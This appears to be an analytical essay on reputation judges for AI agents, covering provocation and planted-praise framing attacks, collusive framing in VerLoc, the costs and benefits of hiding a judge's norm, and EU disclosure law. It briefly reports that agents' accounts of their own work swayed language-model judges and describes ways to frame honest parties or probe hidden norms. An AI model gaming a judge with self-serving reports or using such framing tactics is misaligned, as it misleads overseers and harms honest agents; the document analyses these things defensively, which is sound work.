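In the restaurant experiment, refusing a bad recipient left the donor's reputation unchanged. The two experiments may have produced different results because they gave people different tasks. Participants in the restaurant experiment read plainly that their colleagues thought badly of the recipient, and why. Milinski and colleagues' players had to work out the recipient's standing from a sequence of decisions, and they judged by giving or withholding money. If that explains the difference, a judge that sees a clear summary of the recipient's record will be more likely to excuse a refusal than one that has to reconstruct the record from a log.

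However, this excuse didn't cover recipients with unknown reputations, and refusing one hurt the donor's reputation as much as refusing a recipient with a good one. An attacker therefore doesn't need a good record to provoke an honest agent into a damaging refusal, because a new identity would work just as well.

The neutral level reduces the damage. A single provoked refusal lowers a good agent to neutral, and in the cooperative populations that emerged in Yamamoto and colleagues' simulations, agents help both good and neutral recipients. Suppose an agent is provoked into refusing in a tenth of its meetings and helps in the rest. If only the latest act counted, it would be labeled bad 10 percent of the time. With three levels, it would be labeled bad only about 1 percent of the time, because it has to refuse twice in quick succession to fall from good to bad.

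Dishonest agents benefit from the neutral level too. A cheat that alternates between helping and refusing good recipients moves between good and neutral, so it always receives help but gives it only half the time. Yamamoto and colleagues observe that an agent with a good reputation may refuse because its reputation won't suffer immediately. A harsher system would catch this cheat sooner but would also make provocation more damaging. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes digital trust as easy to lose and hard to gain. Where that is true, one provoked refusal can cancel several acts of help.

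Most participants in the restaurant experiment were Japanese adults, so people elsewhere may judge differently. Both experiments also tested only refusals that the judges had enough information to excuse. If the first step of a provocation had been hidden, even the more lenient participants would presumably have lowered the victim's reputation, as they did for anyone who refused a good recipient.

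### Planted praise

An attacker can also frame a rival by praising it. If a platform punishes sellers who buy fake reviews, an attacker can buy obviously fake five-star reviews for a rival's product and wait for the platform to notice. *Prime and Punishment* (Josh Dzieza, The Verge, 2018) describes the case of Zac Plansky, who found that the rifle scopes he sold on Amazon had received a burst of strange five-star reviews overnight. He reported the reviews, and most of them disappeared. About two weeks later, Amazon suspended him for manipulating reviews.

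An attacker can destroy trust in a well-behaved party by planting false praise that raises its ratings. A judge that assumes whoever gains from false ratings must have arranged them will blame the victim. Standard descriptions of rating attacks omit this method. *TrustGuard* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes *bad-mouthing*, in which attackers use ratings to destroy trust in a well-behaved party, and *good-mouthing*, in which they use ratings to increase trust in a malicious one.

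Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers buy fake reviews for themselves, and five of them buy reviews so crude that the platform notices. Rivals plant equally crude reviews on five honest sellers. The platform then finds ten sellers with crude fake reviews, half of whom are innocent. Cruder reviews are weaker evidence against a seller, because a seller who buys praise wants it to look genuine, while a rival who plants it wants the platform to notice.

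The platform could delete fake reviews without punishing the seller they favour. Rivals would then have no reason to plant praise, but sellers who buy their own reviews would lose only what they paid and could keep trying. Fake reviews are common; Wang and colleagues report that Yelp has identified around 16 percent of its restaurant ratings as dishonest. To punish the buyers without harming their rivals, a judge has to find out who paid. Even a payment trail can mislead if the attacker pays from a source of funds that it shares with the victim.

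### When framing costs the attacker too

Someone who plants reviews through throwaway accounts risks very little. By contrast, *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) analyses a system, also called VerLoc, in which attackers lose standing by framing others. The system checks whether servers in a decentralised network are where they claim to be, without a trusted authority. In the simulations, almost every server is paired at random with at least 80 others. Both servers in each pair measure how long a signal takes to travel to the other and back. A server's confidence score is the share of its pairs in which both times are plausible for the claimed locations, and the system rejects the server's claimed location if the score is below 0.2.

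An attacker can frame an honest server by reporting an implausible time for their pair. VerLoc doesn't try to decide which of the two is lying, so it counts the pair against both.

Random pairing limits how far attackers can lower an honest server's score. If they control a share α of the server's partners, they can reduce its score from *s* to *s*(1 − α), assuming those pairs would otherwise have been plausible as often as any others. A server with a score of 0.4 falls below the threshold only if attackers control more than half of its partners, but for a server with a score of 0.25, more than a fifth is enough. Normal internet delays make more than half of honest servers' pairs fail, so these servers are often closer to the threshold than one might expect. Kohls and Diaz estimate that an attacker needs at least 20 percent of the network to push a noticeable share of honest servers below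 the threshold.

The VerLoc simulations of 1,000 servers tested attackers who lied about their own locations, but these lies also led VerLoc to reject honest servers. It wrongly rejected 23 of the 800 honest servers when attackers ran 20 percent of the network, and 105 of 700 when they ran 30 percent. Attackers who tried to frame particular servers might do more harm.

Kohls and Diaz conclude that attackers have to choose between attacking many servers and staying undetected, because each attack lowers the attacker's own score. But a group of attackers can spread this loss among its members. A server with 80 partners and a score of 0.4 has 32 plausible pairs, and it falls below the threshold if 17 of them fail. Seventeen attackers can cause this by each spoiling one pair, which lowers each attacker's score by only 1.25 percentage points. If the attackers also start at 0.4, each can spoil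 16 pairs before its score reaches the threshold, so a group can frame slightly fewer servers than it has members before any member falls below the threshold.

### What the judge needs to know

Most defences against provocation aim to give the judge the information it lacked when it condemned the victim. The most direct defence is to record what happened before the refusal. In the computing-time example, the judge needs evidence that the attacker failed to deliver, so private deals would have to leave a record, such as a promise signed by one party and a receipt signed by the other. The norm must also use that evidence, because under Image Score the victim would still get a bad label even if the record were complete.

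The judge may need to check more than one earlier act, because the attacker's failure to deliver might itself have been justified. If the judge has a record of 90 percent of acts and needs three particular ones to settle who started the dispute, it has all three only 73 percent of the time. When one is missing, the judge could leave the victim's label unchanged, as people in the restaurant experiment did after a justified refusal. But then a defector that knew part of the record was missing could refuse good recipients without hurting its own label.

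A judge can also learn something from a sequence of refusals without seeing what caused them. Suppose agents with good records refuse an honest recipient 2 percent of the time, by mistake, and refuse one that has cheated them 90 percent of the time. If 5 percent of recipients provoke others in this way, then after one such refusal the chance that the recipient is a provocateur is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70 percent.

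After refusals by two such agents, the chance is about 99 percent. A refusal by an agent with a good record can therefore be better evidence against the recipient than against the agent. To calculate this, the judge must know how often honest agents refuse by mistake, and must know that the two agents acted independently. Two agents who agreed to refuse an honest recipient could use this rule to frame it as a provocateur.

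The judge could instead let the accused agent explain its refusal. The explanation helps only if the judge can check it, because a defector can also claim that the recipient cheated it first. If a good label is worth 5 and a check exposes a false excuse a quarter of the time, the penalty for a false excuse must exceed 20 to deter one. If the check also wrongly rejects one true excuse in ten, an honest victim who answers loses at least 2 on average to wrongful penalties. Some victims will have no proof, and a legal right of reply wouldn't give them any. Language-model judges have another problem, because *Gaming the Judge* found that agents' accounts of their own work influenced these judges' verdicts.

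A victim's explanation can be more credible if it reported the missing computing time before the attacker made its public request, because it didn't yet know it would need an excuse. The judge can use this only if complaints have reliable dates. Defectors could file complaints against every partner in advance, but that pattern is easy to notice. Charging for each complaint would discourage this, though it might also keep some honest victims from reporting.

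Counting a dispute against both sides, as VerLoc does, requires the least knowledge about the dispute. The judge doesn't have to decide who is right, because an agent that repeatedly provokes others accumulates more disputes than any of its victims. If one attacker provokes 20 agents, it has 20 disputes on its record and each victim has one. But the rule also penalises innocent agents, which might respond by avoiding strangers, since any dealing could turn into a dispute.

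The rule also works less well in markets than in VerLoc, where random pairing prevents attackers from concentrating on one target. In a market, 20 attackers can choose the same victim, which then has 20 disputes on its record while each attacker has one. An agent that cheated 20 honest customers would have the same record. To tell the two cases apart, the judge has to know whether the 20 accusers acted independently, and if new names are easy to create, it may not know whether they are 20 different parties.

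## Whether hiding the norm makes a judge harder to game

A judge that can't tell 20 independent accusers from one party with 20 accounts could try a different defence, which is to keep attackers from finding out how it assigns labels. Some judges of people already do this, though not always for this reason. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, mention that the credit-scoring companies FICO, Experian and Equifax hide the details of their models to protect trade secrets. As a defence against gaming, the argument for opacity runs as follows:

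1. Agents can game a norm only if they know it.
2. Hiding the norm keeps them from knowing it.
3. Hiding the norm therefore reduces gaming.

The argument also takes for granted that less gaming makes the labels more accurate.

The first premise is too strong, because some attacks work whatever the norm is. An agent can help a dummy that has a good label, or cheat a victim where the judge can't see and then provoke it. A model trained against a judge, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, can also exploit the judge's flaws without working out its rule. Hiding the norm matters more against a defector that tries to keep its good label by refusing to help recipients with bad labels, because that works only under some norms.

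The second premise depends on what else agents can see. They may be able to question a copy of the judge or read its verdicts on others, and they can pool what they learn. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign in which people donated their data to help reverse-engineer the secret credit score SCHUFA. Learning a secret norm still takes time and effort, and many agents will act before they have learned it fully, so the conclusion depends on what half-informed agents do.

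### A hidden cutoff

Suppose agents who start with a score of 10 or more are qualified, and each agent can raise its score by up to 2 without becoming more qualified. If the judge announces a cutoff of 12, agents who start between 10 and 12 raise their scores to 12 and pass. Agents who start below 10 can't reach 12, so the judge sorts everyone correctly.

If the judge hides the cutoff, agents act on what they believe it to be.

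| Cutoff agents believe in | What agents do | Cutoff that sorts them correctly | Mistakes if the judge keeps 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (announced) | Those from 10 to 12 move to 12 | 12 | None |
| 11 | Those from 9 to 11 move to 11 | None | Rejects everyone from 10 to 12 |
| 13 | Those from 11 to 13 move to 13 | 10 | Rejects everyone from 10 to 11 |

When agents believe the cutoff is 11, qualified and unqualified agents end up with the same score, so no cutoff can separate them. When they believe it is 13, those below 11 give up and keep their real scores, so a cutoff of 10 sorts everyone correctly. Hiding the cutoff can therefore reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on what agents believe, but it can't improve accuracy in this example because the announced cutoff already sorts everyone correctly.

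To avoid harm in the last case, the judge must also know what cutoff the agents expect. Suppose they believe the cutoff is 11, but the judge assumes they believe it is 13 and lowers the actual cutoff to 10. The judge then accepts unqualified agents who started at 9.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the increase in a judge's error rate from hiding its rule. In their model, each agent that can't see the rule estimates it from past cases and verdicts, then responds to that estimate. The judge uses the same rule whether it is published or hidden, as would an operator that designs a rule to withstand gaming and keeps it secret as an extra precaution.

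Some agents get a different verdict when the rule is hidden. Ghalme and colleagues prove that all of them would have passed under the public rule and fail under the hidden one. Hiding the rule corrects a mistake if such an agent is unqualified and makes a mistake if it is qualified. Let *E* be the share of all agents whose verdict changes, and *e* the public rule's error rate. The unqualified agents in *E* are among the public rule's errors, so they make up at most *e*, and the qualified ones make up at least *E* − *e*. The price of opacity is therefore at least

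(*E* − *e*) − *e* = *E* − 2*e*.

If a public rule misjudges 5 percent of agents, for example, accuracy falls if hiding it changes more than 10 percent of the verdicts. When hiding the rule changes fewer verdicts, accuracy can fall or improve. In one of the simulations, hiding the rule improved accuracy no matter how many past cases agents had seen.

The extra error from hiding the norm may persist even as agents' estimates improve, as the cutoff example shows. If agents put the cutoff at 11.9 when it is 12, those who need to raise their scores stop at 11.9 and fail. The judge then rejects every agent who starts with a score from 10 to 12, although the estimate was nearly right. An estimate of 12.1 does very little damage, because only agents between 10 and 10.1 give up.

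In a simulation with scores drawn from a bell curve, hiding the norm raised the judge's error rate by about 50 percentage points when agents had seen only a few cases. The increase fell to about 30 points and levelled off once they had seen around 100, by which time their estimates of the cutoff were very accurate. These agents aimed exactly at their estimated cutoff. More cautious agents would add a safety margin, which would presumably make the increase smaller.

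Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper and simulated how applicants would alter six features, such as how much of their card credit they used. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few cases, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When they had seen few, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under the public rule failed under the hidden one.

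Applicants with few or unrepresentative contacts did worst. In a simulation where people learned from others up to two links away in Prosper's social network, one applicant would have passed with her original features, but nearly all her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and failed. The study used Prosper's credit grades to define who was qualified, so it doesn't show how many of these applicants would have repaid.

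A judge that knew exactly how agents would respond to its hidden rule could avoid the problem by choosing the rule with that response in mind. Ghalme and colleagues consider such a judge less realistic. A judge that hides its rule usually loses the ability to predict what agents will do.

### Agents that remember earlier rules

A judge could try to correct its rule as it makes mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a judge that meets agents one at a time and can change its rule between them. Agents don't know the current rule but know the earlier ones, as students may know a university's past admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it.

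In some settings, a judge that hides its rules may have to make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one that announces each rule. In others, it may have to make *k* times as many, where *k* is the largest number of starting points from which agents can reach the same set of features. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The first factor comes from agents' memory. Suppose qualified agents can present either of two credentials. The judge has long accepted only the first, then secretly switches to a rule that accepts only the second. Agents switch once the new rule has more than half the weight in their average. Until then the judge rejects them, producing 7 wrongful rejections if γ = 0.9 and 69 if γ = 0.99.

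The factor *k* arises because the judge loses information. An agent that knows it can't pass leaves its features unchanged, so the judge sees the real ones. An agent that is unsure whether it can pass may change its features anyway, and the judge then can't tell which of *k* possible sets of features it started with.

Both results describe the worst case, in which an opponent chooses which agents the judge meets. The model also assumes that the judge never randomises and that one of its candidate rules would make no mistakes if agents knew about it. When there are few candidate rules, a cautious method can keep the number of mistakes roughly in line with the number of rules. A typical market should be less harsh. But an operator that secretly rotates its norms to confuse agents who game them can expect a similar problem, because honest agents will keep following the old norm and get bad labels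 for it.

### Randomness that agents can see

A judge can also be unpredictable without hiding its rule from the agent it judges. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares two judges that draw a rule at random for each agent. One draws the rule after the agent has responded, so the agent knows only the odds. The other draws the rule first and shows it to the agent. In both cases, an opponent chooses the next agent knowing the odds but not the draw.

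The judge that shows its draw does better. Its *regret*, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule, grows more slowly than the number of agents, so the average regret per agent approaches zero. The judge that draws afterwards has no such guarantee. In the version of the model where changing features takes effort, it can make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best rule in the worst case, where Δ is the largest number of alternatives directly open to any agent. If Δ is 20 and the best rule would make 100 mistakes, that is at least 500.

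Openness can help the judge, as one of the methods that Ahmadi and colleagues propose shows. In a few randomly chosen rounds, the judge accepts everyone. Agents who know this have no reason to change their features, so the judge sees their true features and can use them to improve its rule. If agents didn't know, they might manipulate their features anyway. The drawback for a reputation judge is that it would give some cheats a good label they don't deserve.

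*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* found that a judge may need a random rule to be as accurate as possible, but Podimata points out that random rules can create legal problems.

### When it helps to say less

Hiding the cutoff can help more when no public cutoff can be high enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and agents with at least 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If the judge announces the highest possible cutoff, 2, every agent above 1 finds it worthwhile to reach it, so the judge classifies only 55 percent of agents correctly.

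Now suppose the judge says nothing, and agents think there is a 90 percent chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. Those between 0.9 and 1.8 settle for 1.8. An agent at 1.85 believes it will probably pass already, so it won't pay 0.15 to remove a 10 percent risk. An agent at 1.95 has to pay only 0.05, so it moves to 2. Since the cutoff really is 2, only the qualified agents pass, and accuracy rises to 100 percent. (Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a judge that rejected everyone would be right 95 percent of the time.)

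This works only because agents are badly wrong about the cutoff. The 45 percent of agents who move to 1.8 all fail, and any one of those verdicts shows that the cutoff isn't 1.8. Once the news spread, everyone above 1 would move to 2 and accuracy would fall back to 55 percent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that agents form their beliefs from the rule's past use, but past use would also have produced verdicts like these.

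They also prove a more general result for judges whose cutoff is at least as high as the score that makes an agent qualified. Such a judge never accepts more unqualified agents by hiding its cutoff than by publishing it, but partial disclosure never makes it reject fewer qualified agents than full disclosure does. This is because reaching the cutoff is worth most to an agent that is certain where it is, so any agent that would make the effort when unsure would also make it when sure. For a reputation judge, hiding the cutoff can keep some cheats from getting good labels, while full disclosure gives honest agents their best chance of getting them.

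A judge that has set its cutoff too low can sometimes correct the mistake by revealing only part of the truth. Suppose again that agents are qualified at 10, and that a good label adds 2 to an agent's utility while each extra point subtracts 1. If the judge publishes a cutoff of 11, everyone above 9 passes. Suppose it instead reveals only that the cutoff lies between 10.5 and 12, and agents consider every value in that range equally likely. Each extra point within the range then raises an agent's chance of passing by two thirds, which adds 1.33 to its expected utility and subtracts only 1. Any agent that raises its score at all therefore raises it to 12, and this is worthwhile only for agents above 10, who are qualified.

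A wider range can stop gaming completely. Suppose the judge sets the cutoff at 10 but says only that it is between 9 and 11. An extra point now raises an agent's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, which exactly offsets the effort of getting it, so nobody gains by inflating their score. The judge sorts everyone correctly, and qualified agents don't have to inflate their scores as they would to meet a public cutoff of 12.

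However, agents would eventually work out the real cutoff from the verdicts. The judge could make their uncertainty permanent by drawing a new cutoff between 9 and 11 for each agent, but it would then accept a quarter of the unqualified agents between 9 and 10 and reject a quarter of the qualified ones between 10 and 11. The right range also depends on what agents believed beforehand. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for the best disclosure when those beliefs are evenly spread over a range, but show that finding it is NP-hard in general.

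### Hidden weights and balanced effort

Economists also argue for letting the agent know what the judge might reward but not how much each thing will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, model a worker who divides effort between two tasks and privately knows which is easier. In their model, workers who are unsure how much each task will count towards pay balance their effort more evenly than workers under transparent schemes in which pay rises linearly with performance.

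For example, suppose an agent has 10 hours to spend on accuracy and speed. An hour adds 1 point to its accuracy score or 1.2 to its speed score. If the judge publicly adds the two scores, the agent spends all 10 hours on speed. Suppose instead that the judge will count only one of the scores, with equal odds, and that the agent is risk-averse and values a score of *s* at √*s*. If it spends *a* hours on accuracy, its expected value is

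½√*a* + ½√(1.2(10 − *a*)),

which is highest when *a* is about 4.5. The agent does some of both because it doesn't want to risk a score of zero.

The result depends on the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that cared only about its average score would still spend all its time on speed. Even a risk-averse agent would spend just two hours on accuracy if an hour on speed added 4 points. Ederer and colleagues likewise find that opacity is more attractive when the worker is risk-averse and only slightly prefers one task, and when the employer needs both tasks done. But opacity also exposes the worker to more risk. An AI agent that does thousands of small jobs, with a separate draw for each, would face little risk overall, so it would have less reason to balance its effort.

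A public rule can sometimes produce the same balance. If the judge announces that it will count only the lower score, the agent in the example spends about 5.5 hours on accuracy and 4.5 on speed, which makes the scores equal. The case for hidden weights is therefore strongest when the judge can't use a rule like this, perhaps because its measurements are too unreliable.

A hidden rule favours agents that are good at discovering it, which weakens another argument for opacity, that a public rule favours skilled gamers. Suppose half the agents in the cutoff example have discovered the cutoff, and the rest never change their scores. With a cutoff of 12, the judge rejects uninformed agents between 10 and 12, and with a cutoff of 10, it accepts informed ones from 8 upwards, so no cutoff is right for both groups. An operator with the resources to question many models or collect thousands of verdicts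 is likely to be among the informed, so opacity could increase the advantage of skilled gamers instead of removing it.

### Why the models disagree

| Work | What agents know | What the judge does | What serves the judge better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalme and colleagues | Some past verdicts | Keeps the rule it would have published | Publishing, if hiding would change enough verdicts |
| Shao and colleagues | Past rules | Changes its rule after mistakes | Publishing, in the worst case |
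| Ahmadi and colleagues | The odds, or the rule drawn | Draws its rule at random | Showing the draw, in the worst case |
| Cohen and colleagues | A shared set of possible rules and their odds | Chooses what to reveal, knowing agents' beliefs | Often partial disclosure, sometimes silence |
| Ederer and colleagues | The possible weights | Leaves the weights uncertain | Opacity, if agents are risk-averse and balance matters |

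Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the judge can predict agents' responses. In Cohen and colleagues' model, the judge knows what agents believe and chooses what to disclose based on that. Ederer and colleagues' employer similarly designs the uncertainty that the worker faces. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, agents form beliefs that the judge doesn't know, and the judge does worse when those beliefs are wrong. Shao and colleagues' judge has to wait for agents to catch up with its changes.

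The operator of an AI reputation judge will rarely know what thousands of agents believe about its norm, and those beliefs will change as verdicts accumulate. For a fixed norm, the results that favour publishing it therefore seem the better guide. They are weaker evidence about how often secrecy would do serious harm in practice, since two describe worst cases and the third relies on simulated behaviour.

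### What a judge can disclose

A judge can publish only part of how it judges. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a judge with a weighted score could reveal details such as the weight of one feature, the most important features, or the features it ignores. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates that it will ask about lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral. An AI reputation judge could decide separately whether to disclose its aim, its norm, its weights, the evidence it uses, and the timing of its audits.

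Operators have little reason to hide what a label is supposed to measure, such as whether an agent delivers what customers paid for, because buyers need to know this to interpret the label. Knowing the aim isn't enough for agents to work out how to behave, since two judges with the same aim can treat an agent that refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation quite differently.

Honest agents can lose a lot when the norm is secret. Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1, the label depends only on the latest act, and an agent meeting a known defector thinks Image Score and Stern Judging are equally likely. If it refuses to help, it has an even chance of a bad label and loses 2.5 on average. If it helps, it runs the same risk and loses 1 more. If it knew the norm, it would help under Image Score and lose 1, or refuse under Stern Judging and lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.5. Secrecy raises that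 average to 2.5. An attacker with a good dummy loses nothing from secrecy, because its trick works under both norms.

A gamer who knows the exact weights can work out which feature gives the most points for the least effort. If the judge publishes only a list of the features that count, without their weights, honest agents still know what to work on. Hiding the weights matters less where public weights can already make honest work the best choice, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of the student.

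An agent that knows the judge accepts signed receipts but that it can't see private promises can insist on a receipt. A provocateur can use the same information to misbehave where the judge won't see it. Honest agents don't need to know exactly how the judge links reviewers by their source of funds to detect fakes, but a Sybil attacker who knew could fund each wallet separately. It therefore makes sense to publish what evidence honest agents have to supply and to say less about how the judge checks it.

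Secrecy has its clearest benefit in the timing of audits. Suppose a judge audits a quarter of private meetings, which is more than the 20 percent needed to deter private refusals when *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. If an agent knew which meetings the judge would audit, it could help in those and refuse in the rest. The judge should still announce the audit rate, because an agent that doesn't expect audits has no reason to behave differently.

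An audit date also stays secret longer than a norm, because the judge can draw a new date every time. Past audits then don't help agents predict the next one, whereas an agent that has learned a fixed norm can keep using it. Ahmadi and colleagues' finding that the judge should show its draw is consistent with this. Their judge draws the rule for interpreting what it sees, and qualified agents need to know that rule to show that they qualify. An audit draw determines whether the judge sees an act, and an honest agent acts the same way whether or not the judge sees it.

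### Liars and provocateurs

The four strategic classification models above cover agents that change their own features, but not agents that lie about others or provoke them. Podimata likewise limits her survey to changes in features and leaves out research on people who misreport the outcomes a judge learns from. The results therefore don't settle whether secrecy would protect honest agents from others' lies and provocations.

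The benefit of secrecy against false complaints depends on what each complaint costs. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, a rival that knows the penalty threshold can send just enough complaints to bring an honest seller up to it. If the threshold is secret and accounts are free, the rival can send more. Hiding the threshold is more useful if each complaint requires a purchase, because the rival then has to buy extra products to be sure of reaching it. But secrecy also prevents the seller from knowing how close it is to a penalty.

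A provocateur can often learn what it needs to know about a hidden norm by testing the judge. It can publicly ask an honest agent for help while everyone knows it is a defector, and see what label the agent gets for refusing. If the label stays good, the provocateur has learned that the judge excuses such refusals, and can misbehave in private before its next request. The provocateur loses nothing on the first attempt, but the honest agent has to risk its label without knowing which choice is safe.

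## The case for notice, reasons and appeal

An honest agent has a complaint against the judge if it must act without knowing which choices could damage its label, even if secrecy makes the labels more accurate on average. Some arguments for disclosure rest on such complaints, so they would still apply if hiding the norm reduced gaming.

### Rules that nobody can follow

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. One is to write a code and keep it secret. Fuller describes law as an attempt to govern people's conduct by rules, and people can't follow a rule they don't know. He accepts that few people read the law, but thinks publication is worthwhile because others copy the few who do. Publication also lets the public criticise the rules and check whether officials apply them.

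Rex can publish his rules and still fail, either by demanding the impossible or by applying different rules from those he announced, and reputation judges can fail in both ways. Under Shunning, an agent that receives a request from a bad recipient gets a bad label whatever it does, so knowing the norm helps only if the agent can avoid meeting such recipients. A language-model judge may not apply the rule in its prompt, as Wei and colleagues found, so an operator that published the prompt could be announcing one norm and applying another. The operator would do better to publish the judge's verdicts on a set of sample cases and update them whenever the model changes.

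Publishing a rule also helps attackers, such as a seller that wants to stay just under a complaint threshold. This is a stronger reason to hide some details of measurement than to hide which acts count as good. An honest seller can follow the rule "don't invent product attributes" without knowing the threshold, but an agent deciding whether to refuse a known defector has to know whether the norm excuses refusals.

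When disclosure does help a provocateur, it harms someone else, and the guidance does little for that victim if they didn't read the rule in time.

### Grounds that an agent can dispute

An agent can't answer an accusation it hasn't seen. If a seller with 1,000 customers learns only that its score has fallen, it doesn't know which sale to investigate. It also can't tell whether the judge got a fact wrong or applied the norm wrongly, and these errors need different answers.

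Reasons can also reveal the norm. Suppose a judge tells a seller that its complaint rate was 8 percent and that it would have kept its label at 7.5 percent. The seller has learned the threshold from a single verdict, and an attacker could learn it just as quickly with a throwaway account. Reasons can expose honest reporters to retaliation as well, because a seller with few customers may guess who reported it even if the judge leaves out the name.

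A judge can reduce these risks by explaining which conduct and evidence it relied on without giving the exact threshold. The seller could then dispute the complaints, but someone else with access to the full rule would have to check whether the judge had applied the threshold correctly.

### Unequal access to the rule

Some agents can learn a secret norm more easily than others. If learning it takes 65 relevant verdicts, as in the earlier example of two similar judges, an agent that sees one a day needs about two months. An operator with 1,000 agents that each see a different verdict every day needs about an hour and a half.

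Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study what happens when people infer a hidden decision rule from their peers, such as friends who have applied for a loan. Different groups then learn different things about the same rule. If everyone in a group has the same income, for instance, their results don't show how much income matters. The researchers prove that a rule chosen to maximise welfare across all groups can lower the true quality of some groups. But they also find many natural cases in which every group can improve as much as possible, even with unequal information.

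Publishing the norm removes the advantage of inside knowledge, but agents with more of what Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability will still have an advantage in exploiting the norm. Whether publication is fairer overall depends on which of these advantages is larger, although an honest agent without contacts at least no longer has to guess what the norm is.

The judge's operator may be the best-informed insider if it also sells in the market being judged. European law requires a platform that treats its own goods differently from other sellers' goods, for example in ranking or access to data, to describe the difference in its terms and conditions.

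### What European law gives businesses

That duty comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers platforms where businesses sell to consumers. Article 5 requires these platforms to state the main parameters that determine ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. The preamble includes rating and review mechanisms among the things that produce a ranking, so the duty seems to cover a reputation score that moves sellers up or down.

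Platforms don't have to disclose their algorithms or any information that would, "with reasonable certainty", make it possible to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A mere possibility of manipulation isn't enough to justify withholding information, and the preamble adds that a platform's commercial interests never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters. The exception mentions harm to consumers but not to honest sellers whom a rival might frame.

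The regulation also covers reasons and complaints. A platform that restricts a seller's goods must give its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, and under the preamble, lowering a seller's ranking can count as a restriction. The reasons must refer to specific facts, including the contents of any third-party notification that led to the decision. Search engines must also let a website's owner inspect a notification that led them to demote or remove the site. According to the preamble, this helps prevent competitors from abusing notifications.

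Sellers can complain to the platform for free and must get an individual answer. Small platforms are exempt from this, and a platform may keep its decision in place while it handles the complaint. Platforms must normally give at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms. They can skip the notice to deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud, so the rule needn't stop them from closing a newly discovered loophole.

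The regulation remains in force in December 2026, but it may be repealed. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Commission considers much of the regulation redundant since the Digital Services Act, a later law on online platforms (Göhsl, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and would repeal only parts of it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by 24 November, when the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin published *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around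 The Globe* (2026).

### What it gives people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a separate right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated their credit as insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on case C-203/22, explains that Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It might do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

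A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. Confidential review also suits a reputation judge that agents might game, because an outsider can check the full rule without publishing it.

The company that calculates a score can't always avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with a person. The same rule could apply to a reputation judge whose labels largely determine whom others hire,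 if it judges people.

The Digital Omnibus would also change some GDPR rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that the member states' text would let an organisation treat requests for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention". The example given is somebody who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the organisation. It is unclear whether the provision would cover somebody who sends them to work out a scoring rule.

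The EU's AI Act (2024) also bans some forms of social scoring. The ban applies to AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. A landlord who rejected tenants because of their ratings as buyers in an online market might fall under the second condition, in which case explaining the score wouldn't make the rejections lawful.

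The act also gives people two rights to information. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by such decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

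An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 still seems to apply. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so people may not be able to rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

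| Provision | Protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
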